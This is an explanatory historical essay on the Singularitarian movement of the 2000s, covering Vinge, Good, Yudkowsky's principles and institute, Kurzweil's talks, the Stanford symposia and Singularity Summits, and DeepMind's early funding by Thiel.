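# Singularitarianism in the early 2000s: the public case that machines smarter than humans would reshape the world

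## What was the Singularity, and who called themselves Singularitarians?

Singularitarianism was a movement that formed around 2000 among people who expected technology to create smarter-than-human intelligence, probably within a few decades. They called that event the Singularity. They believed it would change the world more than any earlier invention, and that people should work to bring it about and make it go well. The movement grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. It began on internet mailing lists and in long documents on the web, and in July 2000 it gained a non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute.

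Four people did the most to bring the idea to wider audiences over the next decade. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the word "Singularity" its meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the movement's principles and co-founded the institute. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, made his case with charts of accelerating progress and reached the largest audience. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated when computers would match the processing power of the brain. Much of the confusion in the period's debates arose because these four did not all mean the same thing by "Singularity", and because only some of the people who called themselves Singularitarians meant that they belonged to a movement.

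### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero because it has no value there and its values grow without limit nearby. The earliest use of the word for human history that later writers cite comes from a conversation between John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who died in 1957, and Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend of decades. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). It recalls them discussing the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of them chose the word. On this evidence, neither man was thinking of machines more intelligent than people.

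The British statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

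Good's paper grew out of lectures he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note in the paper that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The philosopher David Chalmers treats the passage as the basic statement of the idea, and remarks in *The Singularity* that people now often use "singularity" to mean Good's explosion. The proviso about docility has been repeated less often than the rest. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was later named, ends its quotation of Good just before the proviso, which is odd because the organisation's work concerned exactly that condition.

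Vinge applied von Neumann's word to Good's machine, apparently without having von Neumann's remark in mind. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. It had struck him that if a human-equivalent machine ever arrived, things would soon be very different, and in some sense unknowable, because people would no longer supply the creative drive. He put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in a short piece he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In it, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models of space and time break down. Writing as a novelist, he said that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put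 a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

### Vinge's 1993 paper

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He now knew of Ulam's report and distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which seemed to be about ordinary progress at great speed. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, fast progress would yield only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

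He saw four ways in which such a mind could come about:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

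The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge based his thirty-year estimate on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had spent the past thirty years promising results in thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

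Vinge reported on a workshop in August 1992 at which the Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, had asked how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the shortfall could be as large as a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, the Singularity might never happen. To his credit, he described in advance what that failure would look like. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

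Two other distinctions in the paper became common vocabulary. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To show that speed alone might not be enough, he asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running enormously fast, and doubted that even "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight. He also contrasted artificial intelligence with intelligence amplification (IA), which means using computers to make people smarter. He thought IA would be easier because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of development in humans, and he pointed out that engineers were already working on it, mostly without realizing it. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

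Vinge named the Singularity but did not campaign for it. He listed human extinction among its possible outcomes and did not think it the most frightening one. He also argued that governments could not prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought people could influence the starting conditions, but admitted that nobody might be able to tell which change was the right one. The people who later called themselves Singularitarians adopted his idea and most of his reasoning about it, and added their own enthusiasm for the event.

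### How one word came to cover several events

By the end of the 1990s many writers were using "Singularity" for rapid change in general. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted his letter from the March 2000 issue of *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine. He was replying to a columnist who had defined the Singularity as rapid change and the resulting failure of prediction. Yudkowsky explained how the meaning had shifted. Vinge had taken the image from the black hole, where models break down. Others then used graphs to estimate when the event would happen. The most famous graph compared Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, with a guess at the brain's computing power, and gave a date of 2035. Still others, including Yudkowsky, speculated "half-seriously" that progress after the event would run to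 infinity. People then combined the two ideas, until any graph that went to infinity could be called a Singularity. One example he gave was world population, which fitted a curve that reaches infinity in 2029 but has nothing to do with intelligence.

This complaint has a mathematical basis. An exponential curve, however steep, has a finite value on every date, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. A hyperbola of the form 1/(T − t) does have one, because its value grows without bound as the time t approaches the date T. A forecast based on exponential growth, as Kurzweil's was, therefore contains no date at which the curve breaks down, and the forecaster has to give some other reason for calling a particular year the Singularity.

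Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the word "Singularity" for the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of people's predictions. He credited Vinge with first applying the word to the future, which overlooks von Neumann. Even the movement's own introduction for newcomers, Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, did not follow Yudkowsky's definition. It began by defining the Singularity as "the time when technology progresses infinitely fast", and only afterwards introduced the artificial intelligence that was supposed to cause it.

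### The word "Singularitarian"

The first people to make a cause of the Singularity were transhumanists, particularly Extropians, the libertarian branch of transhumanism in the 1990s. Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, compiled a lexicon of their vocabulary (More, 2001). He defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. An Extropian, a word he had coined in 1988, was a transhumanist who shared a particular set of values and sought to live indefinitely long and become more intelligent. Extropians hoped to become "posthuman". "Uploading" meant moving a personality from the brain into a computer, and "deathism" was a disparaging term for accepting death. More left out "singularitarian" and apologised for the omission as one of the lexicon's obvious gaps.

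Mark Plus, an Extropian, had coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean a person who believed the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky wanted it to mean something more demanding. In a later account quoted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he said that Plus "didn't do much with it", so when he decided to build a movement he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus granted it.

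According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky was born in September 1979, launched a Singularitarian mailing list in March 1999, and published two founding documents on 1 January 2000, at twenty. One was a strategy, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which he called the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the event. He added, "I intend to spend my life making it real." In the other, he sought to define who counted as a Singularitarian.

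### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end, a "friend, advocate, defender, and agent of the future known as the Singularity". In an earlier draft he had tried to make every principle a strict test that would hold even for a Singularitarian machine, but found that most then needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four principles as part of the definition. He kept another five as descriptions of what most Singularitarians thought, and said that anyone could reject those and remain a Singularitarian.

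The principle of Singularity concerns what a person believes about the event. It is a loose test of membership, in effect excluding only people for whom the Singularity was not a guiding idea. Yudkowsky admitted people who expected only a great economic boom that would end poverty and hunger, people who expected every human being to become a godlike "Power" with private universes, and people who, like Vinge, thought prediction pointless. He argued that they should all act in much the same way now.

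The activism requirement narrowed the group more, because it excluded people who merely believed in the Singularity, which was all that Plus's original definition had required. "That's the key word – act", Yudkowsky wrote. He gave 25 per cent to a person who helps when the chance arises, 50 to one who looks for chances, and 80 to one who makes plans and creates chances. Because there was not yet much to do, he allowed that for many members activism might consist of waiting for a task, as long as they were willing to act.

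Yudkowsky required, under the heading of Ultratechnology, that the Singularity be a natural event that people cause by technical means. He explained that "if you do something by pressing a button, it's technology", and if you do it by chanting a spell, it is magic. The rule was meant to exclude mystics and anyone who thought history or morality made the Singularity inevitable. It also required an improvement in hardware, whether in a machine or in a brain, so greater intelligence through a new personal philosophy did not count. Yudkowsky did not object to religious motives if members kept them out of the engineering and mentioned them at most once. He suggested that a person who wanted Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. He expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies" and wanted grounds for disowning them in advance.

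Globalism, the last of the four, excluded anyone who wanted a Singularity for himself alone. Yudkowsky gave the example of a woman who believes that the first person to upload her mind into a computer will control everything and leave the rest of humanity behind, and who intends to be that person. She is working for a Singularity, he wrote, but she is a "posthumanist" and not a Singularitarian, just as a man who demands liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. The principle did not require altruism. A member could be in it "for the godhood" if he believed that godhood would be open to everybody, and could even expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity if he accepted that it would exterminate him too. Yudkowsky again feared a takeover of the idea, and he said that without this rule outsiders might correctly call the movement Nazis.

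The five descriptive principles better show the group's mood. Apotheosis is the hope, which Yudkowsky was careful not to call a promise, that the Singularity will bring endless growth and life to every human being. Solidarity is the belief that all humans face the Singularity together, and that their best chance of survival is to create superintelligence soon. Intelligence is respect for greater intelligence above any ideology, on the ground that people today probably have the deepest questions wrong, as all their ancestors did. Independence means that each member pursues the Singularity as a personal goal, without leaders or permission, and would do so even if every other Singularitarian on the planet died "in a tragic trucking accident". Nonsuppression is a rule against holding back other people's technologies, even those that members fear. Yudkowsky applied it to molecular nanotechnology,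 proposed machines that would build things atom by atom. He expected it to lead to a short worldwide war, but still opposed attempts to ban or regulate it.

The document is peculiar as a definition. In it, Yudkowsky both set rules for using the word and disclaimed any authority over it, and two of his four tests serve largely to protect the movement's reputation. But he also made an important distinction between expecting the Singularity and working for it, which his fellow members adopted. Worley writes in the FAQ that a person can think the Singularity will occur and still not be a Singularitarian. Worley also explains there that Singularitarians differed from other transhumanists in that they would work only on technologies that led to the Singularity and leave everything else until afterwards, when people could do it better.

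### The Singularity Institute

According to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its stated mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving machine whose designers have made sure that its goals stay good for people. When the institute obtained tax-exempt status in the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was analysing such designs and had begun to "evangelize" them to other AI projects. The institute's long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly.

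The institute and the *Principles* developed together. Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* on 19 April 2001, one day after he released a draft of a long technical document, *Creating Friendly AI*. In the revised version, he recalls having been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical, and adds that since the invention of Friendly AI "things have gotten a bit more complicated". The change was larger than his wording suggests. If great intelligence does not bring kindness with it, reaching superintelligence quickly is not enough, and the movement has to solve a design problem before it can fully support its own goal. The institute spent the following years on that problem. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

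### Kurzweil's looser definition

Most people who came across the word "Singularitarian" in the 2000s met it in Kurzweil's sense rather than Yudkowsky's. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", where he defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has "reflected on its implications for his or her own life". Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that human life is permanently transformed.

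Kurzweil defines both terms differently from the *Principles*. His Singularity is a period of very fast change, while Yudkowsky's is the creation of a mind greater than a human's, though Kurzweil also expected such minds and thought people would merge with them. Kurzweil's Singularitarian does not have to do anything. Taken literally, his definition does not even require approval, so it would include Bill Joy, the computer scientist who in 2000 called for an end to research on technologies he judged too dangerous, because he had plainly reflected on what they might mean for his own life.

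The wider sense of "Singularitarian" became the common one. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, an entry on the website that Yudkowsky founded, lists people who used the word for anyone who predicts a Singularity, which is close to what Plus meant by it in 1991. The entry also records Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that those who still held to the activist meaning rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

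### Three schools

In September 2007, Yudkowsky made a second attempt to clear up the confusion, this time by sorting ideas rather than people. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) distinguished three theses that speakers were mixing up, and gave each a modest "core claim" and an ambitious "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
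| Accelerating change | People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones. Forecasters can therefore say with fair precision when new technologies, AI included, will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
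| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind and be far stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do. The future after its creation is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can raise intelligence, the loop closes, because smarter minds are better at making minds smarter. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Intelligence surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

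Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. Such a forecast assumes that the future after the Singularity follows a smooth curve, which contradicts the claim that it is unforeseeable. The forecast also conflicts with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Moore's Law describes how quickly human engineers improved their chips, and there is no reason for that pace to continue once faster and smarter minds take over the engineering.

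Someone can hold parts of all three views, as Vinge did in his 1993 paper. He dated the Singularity from a hardware curve, expected a runaway afterwards, and said that human models would fail beyond it. These claims are consistent because he used the curve only up to the point where superhuman minds appear. He was also less strict than the school that bears his name in the table, since he offered guesses about the world after the Singularity, based on analogies with the rise of humankind and with the ways people treat animals.

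The strong form of the event horizon is hard to defend, because a person who cannot foresee what a superior mind will do may still have good reason to expect it to achieve its goals. Yudkowsky illustrated the event horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. But even a weak player facing Deep Blue can predict with great confidence that he will lose. Anyone who hopes to influence what a superior machine brings about therefore most needs to know about its goals, and Yudkowsky's institute had built its programme around them.

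He also listed a "dreaded fourth meaning", apocalyptism, which he ascribed to people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article and learned only that some crazy nerds think some huge nerd thing is going to happen. That version needed no premises and was easy to repeat. Yudkowsky eventually gave up the word on his own website. He wrote that "Singularity" had had a much narrower meaning when the institute began and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", so readers should forget it and think about minds smarter than human ones. He declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete, which includes the *Principles*.

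## How did the argument reach the public, and whom did it reach?

Two books published in 1999, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Moravec's *Robot*, took the argument beyond the mailing lists where the Singularitarians had gathered. Both predicted that computers would overtake human minds within the coming century, and the national press reviewed them, often favourably. Over the next ten years Kurzweil, Moravec and a changing set of allies and opponents argued the case in lecture halls, on the radio and in downloadable recordings. Judging by the venues, most of those who attended in person worked in technology or close to it, and a good many lived within driving distance of Stanford University.

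### Hofstadter's symposium

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, invited Kurzweil and Moravec to Stanford on Saturday, 1 April 2000, to discuss "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The other two main speakers were Bill Joy, who had just called for relinquishment in *Wired*, and John Holland, who had invented genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by imitating natural selection. Four panellists joined them: Ralph Merkle, who worked on molecular nanotechnology; Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*; Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for signals from other civilisations; and John Koza, who used Holland's approach to evolve whole computer programs. Admission was free, and the audience could take part in the last third of the afternoon, according to the announcement that Engelbart (2000) forwarded to his colleagues in *Hofstadter's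 Saturday, April 1st, Special*.

News of the symposium spread quickly among programmers. Callison-Burch's notice on Slashdot, a technology news site, *Spiritual Robots Symposium* (2000), drew 326 comments. csy's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, posted on the same site, reports that people who could not get into the lecture hall filled a second room and watched by live video. The Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), a report by an attendee who had driven 250 miles, puts the crowd at 700 to 800.

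Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the deck, according to the Ceptual Institute report. He wanted speakers who already took something like machine consciousness for granted and would talk about how to live with the results, rather than debate again whether a machine could be conscious. csy also reported that he admitted the panel included no serious doubter. Nobody on it represented the position of the philosopher John Searle, who had argued since 1980 that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Before the event, a comment on the Slashdot notice had asked if the symposium should first settle whether computers can be conscious at all.

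That left two serious disagreements between well-qualified people. Holland and Koza doubted that machine intelligence would come as fast as Kurzweil and Moravec expected, and Holland's doubts were especially deep. Joy wanted to halt the most dangerous research, and Merkle and Moravec told him that it could not be done. Scientists in 2000 did not agree that such machines were even possible, but a newcomer could easily have gone home believing that they did, and that the experts differed only over dates and dangers.

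Jeff Davis, an Extropian who attended, wrote that the audience forgot Joy's "gloom-and-doom message" as soon as he stopped speaking, because they wanted to hear more about wonderful technology. He liked another member's name for the day, "Nerdstock". Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up developing software and hardware because of the possible harm. Everyone laughed except Joy. Within half an hour, according to the Ceptual Institute report, Kurzweil conceded that going ahead at full speed with everything was probably naive. Some of the audience were receptive to Joy's warning and surrounded him in the hallway for most of an hour after the session ended.

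The format left little room for careful explanation. In the transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec opened his talk by answering Joy, who had spoken before him. He then hurried through his plans for household robots, remarking that too many slides would slow him down. His whole forecast depended on a comparison between computers and nervous systems, but he made it only in what reads as a reply to someone in the audience. He said a computer performing a thousand million instructions per second was about equal to a guppy. He spent only one sentence on a large qualification, that the figure depended on how closely one chose to imitate the neurons.

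### From webcast to podcast

The symposium reached people outside the lecture hall through online recordings. Before the event, Mike Steven, an Extropian in England, had tried to persuade his employer to webcast it, and Callison-Burch offered him the tape if he could find someone to digitise and host it. *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, did both through its TechNetCast service. That June, Tripathi (2000), in *spiritual robots replace us?*, passed the news to a mailing list for humanities scholars while the magazine was still releasing the talks in instalments. Kelly (2010), in *Spiritual Robots*, reproduces the page for his own contribution. The page offered video at two connection speeds, a three-megabyte sound file, a transcript and a list of short clips. The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* recommended the recordings as the best academic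 debate on machine intelligence in years. Foresight, a nanotechnology non-profit, was not a neutral reviewer, since Merkle was affiliated with it.

By the middle of the decade, regular conferences and podcasts had replaced the single event and its webcast. The futurist John Smart ran the Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford each autumn through his non-profit, the Acceleration Studies Foundation. The foundation's *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) describes a "community of 3,100", which counts people in touch with the organisation, not conference attendees. Smart aimed the event at anyone whose job involved forecasting, investing, strategic planning or product development. The "technological singularity" hypothesis was only one of eight key questions on the programme.

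In 2005, interviewers from Elon University recorded 22 of those who came. The university's *Accelerating Change Conference, 2005* includes interviews with Vinge, Engelbart (who had demonstrated the first computer mouse) and Smart himself. The others interviewed include an options trader, a designer of hospital information systems, a software tester from Texas, a design consultant, a student from Singapore who hoped to work in software, and a former NASA technical writer interested in space tourism. The interviewers did not pick them at random, so the sample cannot show the proportions of the audience. It does suggest a crowd of technical and business people with wide interests, among whom committed Singularitarians were probably a minority.

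The conference's partner, the website IT Conversations, released the talks as free audio files. Its figures are the best available measure of how widely such recordings were heard. Doug Kaye, who ran the site, distrusted ordinary download counts and used a stricter method, dividing the total volume of audio delivered in a month by the average size of a programme. For March 2005, 4,485 gigabytes divided by 17.22 megabytes gave 260,453 "equivalent" complete listens. IT Conversations (2005) estimated about 10,000 listens for each new programme, more than for older ones, because new programmes appeared on the home page and in subscribers' feeds.

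That would be more than ten times the crowd at Hofstadter's symposium, but the comparison is loose. The estimate covers the whole site, which carried interviews with novelists and talks on open-source software, and it measures data delivered, not people who listened to the end. Even the Accelerating Change recordings of that spring covered topics other than superintelligence, including a debate on property markets inside online games and a talk on game design by Will Wright, the creator of *The Sims*. Still, the site's traffic was growing fast, so 10,000 is a reasonable order-of-magnitude guess for Kurzweil's talk that September.

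The movement's own members were among the listeners. In July 2005, More sent the Extropians' list twenty recordings from the site that looked interesting to him (More 2005, *IT Conversations*). They covered copyright, security, biology and the business of the web, and none was a talk by a Singularitarian. The Extropians and the wider technology world were listening to the same site, which helps to explain how an idea from a small mailing list came to seem familiar in Silicon Valley.

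### What the formats did to the argument

While promoting *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, Kurzweil gave versions of one talk to very different audiences. He spoke at TED, then an invitation-only conference in California, which began putting its talks online for free the following year. He also spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute in New York, and on the public-radio programmes *Science Friday*, *Tech Nation* and *On Point*.

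Kurzweil's talks relied on charts with a logarithmic scale. Each step up the side of such a chart multiplies the quantity by the same amount, usually ten, so steady doubling makes a straight line instead of a steepening curve. Almost anyone in an audience can extend a straight line by eye. The scale also makes some disagreements look small, with good reason. Suppose that computing power doubles every eighteen months, and that a critic thinks the brain does a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil assumed. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the critic's estimate delays the predicted date by only about fifteen years. This is a fair reply to people who disputed estimates of the brain's computing power, but a chart of hardware cannot settle Holland's doubt about whether faster hardware would produce intelligence without a better theory of it.

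In September 2005, podcast listeners received a recording in three parts: Kurzweil's talk, an on-stage interview with Moira Gunn, the host of *Tech Nation*, and questions from the audience. They did not see the charts, although the Acceleration Studies Foundation planned to post speakers' slides separately. The summary in *Podcasts (2005)* calls Kurzweil's vision "unequivocally positive". Among the interview topics it lists are the environmental effects of technologies nobody can yet imagine, the future of education, and how the Singularity would improve people's sex lives. Questions of this sort invited Kurzweil to describe the world after the Singularity but did not press him on whether it would happen.

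Radio producers had to explain the idea in a few sentences, and its meaning changed again. *Rise of the Machines* (2005), broadcast on WBUR's *On Point* on 3 October, introduced the Singularity as the moment when humans and their technology "become one". Kurzweil predicted this for the period, but neither he nor Vinge defined the Singularity that way. The introduction also mentioned sceptics looking on "in doubt and dread", as if doubting the forecast and dreading it were the same attitude. The station listed no guest besides Kurzweil.

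Yudkowsky also wrote an even shorter version, a five-minute spoken introduction for a small conference, though he later admitted it was more like six and a half minutes even when he talked fast. He spoke about intelligence and what would follow from improving it, rather than trends in computer hardware. A speaker can state that argument in five minutes, but defending each of its several steps takes longer than the whole pitch.

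Longer formats gave critics more room. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that encourages thinking on a ten-thousand-year scale, ran monthly seminars at which a single speaker filled the evening and then took questions. The novelist Bruce Sterling used his seminar in 2004 to attack the idea, Kurzweil defended it in 2005, and in 2007 Vinge considered what would happen if the Singularity never came. In late 2006 Kurzweil debated David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which put a webcast online. Gelernter denied what Hofstadter's panel had taken for granted. He thought that anyone who believed a robot run by software could really converse with people was mistaken, because human beings use language in a fundamentally different way. According to MIT News, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who then headed MIT's artificial intelligence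 laboratory, declared no winner and told the audience that he disagreed with both men.

Yudkowsky talked with two critics in 2008 on Bloggingheads, a website that showed two people talking by webcam on a split screen, usually for about an hour. He spoke to John Horgan, a science writer, in June and to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, in November. Neither conversation had slides or a moderator, and each man could interrupt to ask what the other meant. This format tested the argument much better than a keynote did, though it was not always more orderly.

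### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute wanted its own event, so it held the first Singularity Summit in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium on 13 May 2006, with the university's Symbolic Systems Program as host. Admission was again free. Yudkowsky (2006) posted the press release a month ahead in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and warned that seats were filling quickly.

The people who paid for the Summit were largely people who already took the idea seriously. One co-sponsor, Clarium Capital Management, was the hedge fund of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, who moderated the event with the institute's director, Tyler Emerson. Another, KurzweilAI.net, was the keynote speaker's website. The others were United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company; MINE, a design studio; the institute itself; and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, which two first-year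 students had started in 2004.

The organisers invited dissent. Hofstadter returned, this time as a speaker, to ask how likely it was that a network of superminds would eclipse humanity within decades. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who opposed re-engineering human beings, took part from Maine through a life-size three-dimensional display. Todd Davies of Stanford pointed out in the press release that some people thought the Singularity unlikely or undesirable. The same release gave two different definitions of the Singularity, the institute's and Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky presented his three schools in a talk at the second Summit the following year.

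From then on the Summit grew into a two-day conference with about 25 speakers, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. It stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008 and then alternated between New York and San Francisco. The institute put attendance at about 1,000 in a description of itself that IDSIA, a Swiss artificial intelligence laboratory, circulated before a visit in December 2012. The same description listed coverage by *TIME*, *Wired*, *The New York Times* and others, so the idea reached many more people through the press than attended the Summit.

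The programmes from 2006 to 2011, listed in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, were less one-sided than the guest list of 2000. Brooks opened the 2007 speeches with "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, also spoke that year. In 2008 Horgan debated Kurzweil on stage. But a critic usually came for one session, while Kurzweil appeared at all six Summits on the list and in 2009 gave a talk on "Critics of the singularity". The programmes also broadened. By 2010 they included a talk on mice that regenerate tissue and one by the stage magician James Randi on whether scientific consensus exists. The 2011 speakers included the leader of the IBM team behind Watson, the computer that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Ken Jennings, one of the champions it had beaten.

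David Chalmers brought the subject into academic philosophy. He spoke at the 2009 Summit and published *The Singularity*, a careful reconstruction of Good's argument, in a philosophy journal the next year. Other philosophers replied in print, which makes this one of the clearest effects of the Summit series.

The institute put the talks online as video and recruited volunteers to transcribe them. The transcripts vary in quality, which matters to anyone quoting them. In the discussion below the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, one volunteer reports rewording a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and cutting it to about a third of its length, reasoning that speech is not the quickest way to convey information.

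### The 2010 Summit and DeepMind

In August 2010 two of the three founders of DeepMind, a new London company, spoke at the Summit in San Francisco. Shane Legg discussed how to measure intelligence in any kind of agent. Demis Hassabis proposed combining neuroscience with machine learning to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to do intellectual work as well as a human. A profile carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes Hassabis pausing before "AGI", the last word of his opening sentence, as if he had just noticed he was about to say it aloud.

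The founders needed money, and Thiel was a promising investor. Hassabis, once a chess prodigy, went to a party at Thiel's house and talked to him about why the best chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Thiel agreed to see him the next day with Legg and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Business Insider, retelling a *New York Times* account, puts the investment that followed at about $2.25 million. Blockworks, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, dates it to December 2010 and adds that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, got nearly half of the company. Those terms valued DeepMind at roughly $5 million.

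Later accounts have made this link neater than it was. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype and a speaker at the 2011 Summit, often appears beside Thiel as an original backer. Tallinn corrected this in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying that his fund had joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about one per cent. Thiel stopped investing before Google bought the company in 2014. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else did, and declined to invest further in late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer reasonably finds it bizarre that he considered DeepMind too mainstream in 2012.

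The documents therefore show a connection through people and money. Legg and Hassabis spoke at a conference that Thiel had helped to found, and Thiel became their first major investor within months. The documents do not show that the Summit gave the founders their aim. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, and Hassabis said he had prepared for the meeting with Thiel for a year, so he had his project and his investor in mind well before August. The Singularitarians supplied a venue where someone could propose to build AGI and find a person willing to pay for it, and very few such venues existed in 2010.

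Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky, the movement's founder, had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get its funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he knows about that decision first-hand, but a single sentence written years later is weak evidence of how a group of people made up their minds. He added that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. That would be an awkward result for Yudkowsky's institute, which had spent most of its existence arguing that nobody should build such a machine before knowing how to make it safe.

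### What became of the Summit and the institute

Meanwhile, in February 2009, Kurzweil and several partners, including the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, founded Singularity University at the NASA site in California, with Google as a sponsor. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) described a plan to bring graduate students from ten disciplines together for nine weeks to work on problems such as poverty, hunger and pandemics. Students could work on all of these without holding any view about machines smarter than people.

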